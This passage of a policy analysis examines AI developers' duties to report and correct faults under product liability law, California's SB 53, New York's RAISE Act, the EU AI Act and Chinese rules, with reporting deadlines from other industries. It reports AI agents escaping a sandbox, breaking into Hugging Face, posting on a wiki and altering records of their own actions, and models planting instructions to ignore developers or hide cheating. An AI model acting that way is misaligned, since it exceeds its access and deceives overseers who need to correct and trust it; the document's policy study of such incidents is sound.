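- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer of Corvid 3 would easily meet the second and third conditions, which a company that sold toasters for cash 20 years ago may fail. The developer knows that Nestling uses its model, and Nestling can show a message to every parent who opens the app. The parent's notice, with 9 wrong answers in 200 conversations, would do much to satisfy the first condition.

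Under the Restatement, the seller must warn but generally does not have to recall the product unless a law or regulator requires it. That rule made sense when a recall meant finding thousands of cars. A developer that runs its own model can correct every copy at once, and it supplies new answers every day. A plaintiff could therefore argue that if the model gives a wrong dose a week after the notice, that answer is a new defective product, not an old one that the developer failed to recall. Courts would first have to accept that a chatbot is a product, as the judge in *Garcia* was willing to do at an early stage.

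The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless or knew of the defect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

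Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes this defense for software the maker still controls, including when the defect comes from an update or a missing safety update. If Corvid 3 began confusing teaspoons with tablespoons after an update, its developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had worked properly at release. Nestling could also be liable, as the maker of the finished app.

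The directive does not order anyone to issue a correction, so it works more like the copyright safe harbor than the Take It Down Act. A developer may ignore the parent's notice and pay for the injuries. Because the developer is liable whether or not it knew of the problem, it gains nothing by avoiding notices. The notice matters mainly because it gives the developer a chance to prevent the next injury.

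However, it compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover harm to reputation, so it would have given Starbuck nothing for the false stories themselves. Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products.

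## Which laws require developers to report or correct AI incidents?

Some recent laws require developers to report dangerous events involving their models to the authorities, ideally in time to prevent the next one. Most of these laws require only a report and leave any correction up to the developer. The main exceptions are European rules for "high-risk" systems, which do not apply yet, and Chinese rules on illegal content.

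| Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Correction required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Only what the developer's own safety framework promises |
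| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour duty, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | Providers of the largest general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Indirectly, through a general duty to reduce systemic risks |
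| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Set by national law | Investigation, including corrective action |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules | Immediately | Deployers and distributors; the authority too if there is a risk to health, safety or rights | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
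| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content that the provider discovers | "Promptly" | The competent authorities | Depends on other laws; can include suspension of the service | Yes, including retraining |

The number of operations measures how much computing went into training a model. Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders often can't tell whether a law covers a particular model. A small model such as Haiku 4.5 may well fall below California's threshold.

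### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, gives four meanings of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets into a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
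2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

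This threshold is very high for a duty that requires little more than a short letter. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. The legislature evidently considered a broader version, because the same statute's whistleblower chapter also covers thefts of weights that damage property.

The definition excludes almost all ordinary product failures. Suppose Corvid 3's advice to use a tablespoon killed a child. The developer would probably not have to report the death to California, because nobody stole the model's weights, one death is not a catastrophe under the statute, and it would be hard to call a wrong unit conversion a loss of control.

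When the duty applies, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers have the same duty but face no fine under this law for ignoring it. The maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the clause covers.

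SB 53 gives the public two ways to send a notice. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The statute requires the office to review reports from developers but makes review of public reports optional. When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a way for people to contact it, but the law doesn't require it to answer them.

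### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Neither Snow nor the spokesperson said which wording in the law the breach did not meet.

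The breach clearly falls outside the first three meanings, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but the statute counts a loss of control only if it hurts someone.

The provision on deception is harder to rule out. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against each part of the provision and concluded that whether it applied was "far from clear". The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may just have used every means they could find. The public evidence in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.

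The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena agree. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

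The remaining part is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of an event that kills 50 people. But agents that break out of a test and into another company are behaving much as they might in the early stages of a catastrophic cyberattack.

The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing, when METR and Redwood Research published their finding in late August that the agents had altered records of their own actions. The state's conclusion is still defensible because of the catastrophic-risk requirement, but the breach came closer to the threshold than Snow's brief answer suggests.

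To decide whether an incident "demonstrates" such a risk, a developer may need to establish what the agents were trying to do, how hard the barriers were to break and how different the test was from normal use. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require the developer to have it before reporting. The rule also favors developers that investigate slowly or superficially.

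According to Mission Local, the agents' use of DseWiki as a message board also fell outside SB 53. It injured nobody, and although the agents may have been getting around OpenAI's controls, exchanging messages on a dormant programming wiki is even weaker evidence of a catastrophic risk than breaking into a company's servers.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The state also cut the maximum penalties by 90% before the law took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

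New York also changed when the reporting period starts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, in the wording published by the New York State Senate. This is close to the red-flag standard in *Viacom*. It depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the facts the developer already has, so a developer can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion.

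Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. If the Hugging Face breach did not qualify in California, it would not have qualified in New York either, and New York's 72-hour reporting period would not have begun.

New York can add to its rules more easily, though. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may require further information after a critical safety incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. That could include what the developer has done to fix the problem. The office probably could not use this power to rewrite the definition itself. The state is preparing to enforce the law. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, and large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates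 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Why OpenAI reported both cases to the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied to the largest general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Their providers must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
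- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single injury can be enough to require a report. For example, if Corvid 3 is large enough for Article 55 to cover it, its developer would have to report a child's death from the wrong dose.

A code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of the deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure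 and ten for a death. Signatories must also describe their response and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI signed the code. The words "serious cybersecurity breach" plainly cover agents breaking into another company's systems, without requiring injury. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so its report was due no later than July 25. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report before August 2, when its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began.

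The code mentions cybersecurity, but the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and has since disclosed a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that has not signed the code could more easily argue that a break-in with little damage is not a serious incident. Any developer could also argue that the Act does not cover unreleased models, such as one of those in the Hugging Face breach.

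DseWiki is a much less clear case, and The Next Web concludes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The agents edited pages on a site that anyone could edit, so "cybersecurity breach" is a poor fit, and the moderators' wasted time is hardly serious harm to property. OpenAI nevertheless reported the incident to the Commission. It may have read the categories cautiously, or it may have decided to report an event that Reuters was about to make public or already had. Outsiders can't tell which without the report's date. The wiki notification is therefore weak evidence of what the European wording requires, although the Hugging Face notification is good evidence that the wording works for break-ins.

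Reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities. The people who ran the wiki had no right to receive one, nor would the police in Philadelphia have had that right in a similar case.

### Rules that require a correction

Article 20 of the AI Act is the closest European law comes to a duty to act on a known fault in an AI system. A provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If it learns that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

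The phrase "reason to consider" is broad enough that a convincing notice can trigger the duty. The Act also requires deployers to notify the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident. If Article 20 applied to Nestling, the parent's record of 9 wrong answers in 200 conversations would make it very hard for the company to say it had no reason to act.

The Act's strongest corrective duty probably doesn't apply to Nestling, because it covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is normally outside these categories, even if parents ask it about medicine, so the duty doesn't cover most of the products this debate is about.

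Article 73 of the EU AI Act, on reporting serious incidents, will have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the same package of amendments that banned nudification tools. They and the classification rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

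Article 73 normally allows 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate without delay and take corrective action, but before informing the authorities it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer can preserve the evidence by saving an exact copy of the faulty version and its settings, and then correct the version people are using. Any law that copies this rule should explicitly allow developers to do so, because otherwise a cautious lawyer might advise leaving a dangerous model unchanged until the report is ready.

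*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) counts China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services among the four foundations of the country's AI rules. Under Articles 14 and 15 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. It must also give the public an easy way to complain, publish its deadlines for responding, and tell people the outcome.

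These articles contain most of the elements of notice-and-action for a model. An earlier draft would also have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not generate prohibited content again, whether they had found the content themselves or a user had reported it. The final version dropped this deadline. Companies would have had reason to object to it, since retraining may not fully work.

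A duty like China's can also be used for censorship. "Illegal content" in China includes a great deal of political speech, and a provider that must prevent its return has a strong incentive to block whole subjects. The same process of complaint and correction would work just as well for wrong medicine doses, so its value depends on how the law defines a fault.

California and New York impose a weaker corrective duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detecting, investigating and mitigating such incidents. But developers decide what their frameworks promise, and the frameworks only have to cover critical incidents, which are very rare as defined.

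### Voluntary promises

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which its models pursue something other than what their developers or users intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

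| Track | Deadline for telling the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to keep a case private can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

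The six cases that OpenAI disclosed with its framework show why the framework is useful. OpenAI found that an unreleased model in the Astra family had inserted instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. Other models had left instructions for their future selves on hiding evidence of cheating. This looks like using deceptive techniques to subvert a developer's monitoring, but SB 53 would require a report only if there were also evidence of increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework favors disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain, which is a better rule for learning about new kinds of failure.

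It is a weaker rule for victims. The slowest track is for cases that involve third parties, who most urgently need to know. Delaying public disclosure may protect these third parties while they repair their systems, but only if OpenAI has already warned them privately. Fried and Sabin mention no time limit for the review that comes before the tracks, and the earliest of the six cases was about 11 months old when OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI also makes every decision itself. If employees were right that executives wanted the wiki episode kept quiet, an appeal to senior leadership would have gone to the people they were complaining about.

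The framework commits OpenAI to disclosure but not to correction. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Axios that the company acted voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is largely true for misalignment that harms nobody, but OpenAI had already signed a European framework with such standards for serious incidents.

The US government published its own voluntary standard in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a control incident as an uninstructed breach of the operator's controls, and its examples include unauthorized communications with outsiders and unauthorized financial transactions. Both the Hugging Face breach and the wiki episode fit this definition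 far more easily than SB 53's.

The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. An agent's failed attempt to get past a firewall would be a near miss. The state laws would not require the developer to report it to anyone.

The guidance divides reporting into three optional practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Unlike most of the statutes, it separates warning the victim from reporting to an authority. California could indirectly make this kind of guidance binding, because SB 53 lets the state accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the state accepted such a document, a developer that chose to follow it would break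 state law by departing from it. It is unclear whether voluntary practices would count as substantially equivalent or stricter.

The White House task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. This demand is broader than the state laws because it covers correction as well as reporting, but it is also vaguer. No federal statute defines "incident" or "immediately" for this purpose, or sets a penalty for failing to report. The government can still press developers that want its contracts or goodwill, though this will work better on some than on others.

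### GovAI's seven changes

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, starts its brief from the observation that the public learned of the 2026 incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies involved, whether as developers or as victims. The reporting laws did not bring them to light. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
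2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by testing safe harbors.
7. Require developers to make plans to fix failures, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

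Requiring developers to submit plans for fixing failures would do the most to turn a duty to report into a duty to act. A regulator would learn what the developer intended to change and could later check whether it had. An earlier proposal, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), includes a similar final phase, in which developers strengthen their defenses after the government has helped contain an incident. The idea comes from aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens. A plan also suits AI better than an order to eliminate a fault within a set number of days, because the results of retraining are uncertain. The regulator would still need some measure of success, such as a failure rate on tests not used in training, because a developer could carry out its plan in full and leave the model as dangerous as before.

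Better tracing would have helped in Philadelphia, where the police could not connect the tip with Anthropic. It would let outsiders send notices about events the developer missed.

Near misses are more contentious because they are so numerous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, and incident reports in general can reveal new risks and show whether safeguards work. But Anthropic's first pass through its transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. If even 1 in 1,000 of those were a near miss, a rule requiring a report for each one would produce more than 9,000 reports from a single search. As a partial solution, Arnold and Llerena propose letting developers group less urgent events into periodic reports and requiring rapid notice only for the most severe. In urgent cases, they would accept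 a brief notice first and a full account after the developer has contained the problem.

Lawyers have a different objection, that a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If a developer reported that its staff saw an alert, decided the test could continue, and learned two weeks later that its agents had attacked another company, a plaintiff's lawyer would need little more evidence. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, and The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about it.

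Companies seem to limit what outsiders examine, although they usually keep their reasons private. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only 18 days of the episode, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. A court would care most about those questions, and a regulator needs them answered before it can tell whether a correction is adequate.

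The objection is weaker than it seems because plaintiffs can often obtain the underlying emails and logs in a lawsuit anyway. A report only makes existing facts easier to find and explain. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but this protects trade secrets more than it protects the company from enforcement, because the attorney general may also receive the reports and can sue under the law.

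IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If a report gave a company immunity for the incident itself, the company could injure someone and avoid liability by reporting it. A more modest rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report as proof of fault but let them use the logs, emails and testimony behind it. The protection should cover only reports that are complete and on time. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much more candid developers would be with such protection.

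### Proposals in Sacramento and Washington

California is likely to revise its law, SB 53. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI, which opposed a stricter bill in 2024, asked the state to toughen the law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The recommendations the state released on November 18 go much further. They would expand incident reporting, require developers to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

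An emergency order would fill a gap in SB 53, under which California can receive a report of imminent danger within 24 hours but cannot make the developer stop. It would be too drastic for most faults that a notice might describe. For example, shutting down Corvid 3 over a wrong spoon measurement would also shut down every product built on it. The recommendations would need something between a report and a shutdown, such as an order to correct one behavior and prove that the correction works.

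Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A developer that knew its model posed a serious danger would risk having it blocked, which is a stronger incentive to correct a fault than a $1 million fine. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the state reporting deadlines could remain in force.

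The proposals differ in how the government would learn of faults. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so most of the scrutiny would come before the public could send a notice. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator might have to judge a known fault without a fixed rule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a fault at about the same time as the company's staff, without waiting for anyone to decide that it was reportable.

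The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could benefit a third party like Hugging Face, which had to detect and stop the intrusion itself. The Philadelphia police might also qualify, although they would have little damage to claim from a false tip that landed in a spam folder. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

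## How quickly should a developer have to respond?

A sensible deadline depends on how much harm each day of delay causes. A post on a social network does most of its harm early, while a fault in a model can keep causing harm at the same rate for months.

### Posts fade, but faults recur

If the number of new people who see a post halves every *h* hours, a platform that removes the post after *t* hours prevents a fraction 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> of its total potential exposure. For example, if the number halves every hour, removing the post after three hours prevents one-eighth of that exposure.

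*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives for six platforms. The last column below shows the formula's result for a platform that takes 24 hours.

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Exposure prevented by removal after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | Almost none |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | Less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 44% |
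| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 50% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 92% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 99% |

The formula's estimates for Twitter and Facebook are too pessimistic because some interest in a post lasts long after most of it has faded, and each repost can lead to more reposts. Schneider and Rizoiu included both effects in a model, which they fitted to about 758,000 tweets from late 2022 in two debates, one about climate change (#climatescam) and one about nationalist politics (#americafirst and a variant).

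In the climate debate, a typical post led directly to 0.75 others, half of them within about seven and a half minutes. If nobody intervenes, a chain that starts with one such post grows to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including the first. If the platform removes every harmful post in the chain 24 hours after it appears, each leads to only about 0.65 others and the chain grows to about 2.8 posts, 29% fewer. In the nationalist debate, where a typical post led to 0.44 others, the reduction was 13%. Late removal helps more in the climate debate because each post it prevents would have started a longer chain.

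A real 24-hour deadline would probably achieve less than the model predicts, because the model's 24 hours start at posting, while a legal deadline starts with a notice. Truong and colleagues think much of the delay comes before the notice. Schneider and Rizoiu also treat 24 hours as the EU's current rule, but the Digital Services Act sets no number of hours.

Another model, in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulates a platform that removes everything about a false story at the same time. Removal within 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, while removal after four hours cut it by 55.6%. Even the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline is slow for content that spreads this fast.

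Unlike the harm from a viral post, the harm from a faulty model does not fade, because people keep asking new questions. If the model gives *r* harmful answers a day, it gives *rt* of them during a delay of *t* days. The medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice 1,000 times a day would do so 2,000 times in two days, 30,000 in 30 days and 90,000 in 90 days. Because the harm is as great on the ninetieth day as on the first, the case for a deadline of a few hours is weaker than it is for a viral post.

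The harm can also grow faster than this. If a shared jailbreak's use doubled every week, starting at 1,000 harmful answers a day, it would produce about 187,000 harmful answers in 30 days. Counting answers makes less sense for a fault that could help someone build a weapon, since a single success could be a catastrophe. If the chance of a success were 1% each day, the chance of at least one would be 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90.

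### Deadlines in other industries

Software security has the closest equivalent to a deadline for repairs. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors a set period to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that this period would shrink from 90 days to 30 by 2028, because AI now lets attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for shortening its own 90-day period starting in January 2027, and adds that models can now help write the fixes.

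The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on September 11, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines.

| Rule | What starts the clock | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of a severe security incident, or of a flaw that attackers are exploiting | Report to the authorities | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a full notification, with a final report later |
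| US consumer products | Information that a product may be seriously hazardous | Report | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation if the company is unsure |
| US vehicles | The maker's decision that a safety defect exists | Report, then notify owners | 5 working days to report, then 60 days to notify owners |
| US medical devices | Awareness of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Report | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
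| Project Zero's policy | Its report to the vendor | Fix the flaw before publication | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Anthropic's policy for other companies' software, from January 2027 | Its report to the vendor | Fix the flaw before publication | 30 days if severe, 45 otherwise, 7 if attackers are exploiting it |
| India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | A court order or government notice, or a victim's complaint about an intimate image | Remove the content | 3 hours after an order or notice, 2 hours after a victim's complaint |
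| US Take It Down Act | A valid request | Remove the image | 48 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred | Report | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for AI | Awareness of a serious incident | Report | 2 to 15 days |

The deadlines measured in hours apply to deleting an identified item or sending a report. None of the laws in the table gives a manufacturer a fixed number of days to redesign a dangerous product. The two disclosure policies come closest, but a vendor that misses their deadlines breaks no law, although the flaw then becomes public and attackers can read about it.

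The American reporting rule for consumer products dates from 1974, when a spokesman for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) called its requirements unprecedented in the history of consumer protection (CPSC 1974). The rule handles slow investigations well. A company unsure whether it must report may investigate, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. The duty to report applies even if nobody has been injured.

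Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says a customer's complaint or a news story can start the time limit, as can the company's own discovery. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. A law on AI faults could borrow the American presumption of knowledge and treat developers that take too long to assess a notice as aware of the fault.

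### Do deadlines make companies faster?

Publicly disclosing a flaw seems to speed up its repair. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied patches for flaws recorded by the CERT Coordination Center and the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Project Zero's record suggests that vendors fix flaws faster when researchers set a publication deadline in advance. Its members had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), which is still updated. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, counting short extensions. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years.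 Schoen (2022) found that the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 in roughly three years.

This is good evidence that vendors can meet a deadline, but weaker evidence that the deadline made them faster. There was no comparison group, and vendors may have improved for other reasons. Schoen acknowledges that Project Zero's reports may get faster action than other people's. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 95% of 73 recent flaws within 90 days, but it counted only flaws that Project Zero had reported and vendors had fixed since October 1, about four and a half months earlier. This left out most of the slow repairs and made vendors look faster.

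Schoen's data on web browsers suggest that some AI developers could act faster than software vendors. Across 75 flaws in three browsers, it took an average of 8.8 days to write a public patch and another 37.3 to release it in a new version. A developer that runs its own model can skip most of that second wait because users don't have to install anything, though it may need much of the time for testing.

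Deadlines work less well when there are more reports than people can handle. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had acknowledged 71% and patched 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and some may have been false positives, so the 12% figure does not mean that maintainers missed most of their deadlines. But Anthropic says that it has not yet published some severe flaws that are past its current 90-day limit, and that it is giving their maintainers another 30 days. The extension is considerate toward people who may be volunteers, but it also shows them that the deadline is negotiable.

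Fines have not made companies report product hazards reliably. Paley Rothman's *CPSC Reporting Requirement Penalties Continue* describes a $725,000 settlement in January 2013 over a company's alleged failure to report. The law firm took the fact that penalties were continuing nearly 40 years after the 24-hour reporting rule began as a sign that companies needed better compliance systems. But regulators can penalize only the companies they catch, and nobody knows how many others reported on time because they feared a fine.

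The five-day deadline for reporting vehicle defects starts only when the maker decides that a safety defect exists, which is a weakness because a company can put off deciding. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014 for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. Some of its employees had known of problems with the switch for about a decade, and the company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

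### The case against short deadlines

Rushing a correction can do more harm than waiting. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot can release a hurried correction after 10 days or a well-tested one after 30. If the hurried version has a 50% chance of failing, and the developer would take another 60 days to notice the failure, the expected number of dangerous answers is 10,000 + 0.5 × 60,000 = 40,000, compared with 30,000 if the developer waits for the tested version.

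Vendors raised two less obvious objections when Project Zero consulted them about shorter deadlines. Silvanovich reports that they feared having to fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones without them. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors did this. The vendors also warned that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadline in stages. The same approach would suit an AI law, since AI developers have little experience of fixing faults on a schedule.

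Small companies have fewer people to investigate and fix problems. Anthropic says that even with strong AI tools, the bottleneck is the human work of assessing flaws and preparing patches. It promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large batches of reports. An AI law could similarly give small companies more time to make lasting corrections. It would be harder to justify giving Nestling more time to switch off a feature that it knows gives children the wrong dose, because switching it off takes little staff time.

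AI faults are hard to reproduce, which is a better reason to be cautious about copying software deadlines. Project Zero sends vendors detailed, reproducible reports, and Silvanovich says it is reasonable to treat poorer reports differently. Most notices about a chatbot will be poorer, so a developer should be able to meet its assessment deadline without confirming the fault, provided it records which version it tested and how many times, tells the sender this, and asks for any missing details.

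### Separate clocks

The usual answer to these objections is to set separate deadlines for acknowledging a notice, temporarily limiting the harm and making a lasting correction. Suppose the medical chatbot's developer added a filter after two days that caught 90% of the dangerous answers, and finished the lasting correction after 45 days. Users would receive 2,000 + 43 × 100 = 6,300 dangerous answers, about a fifth of the 30,000 they would receive if the developer took 30 days to make the correction and added no filter.

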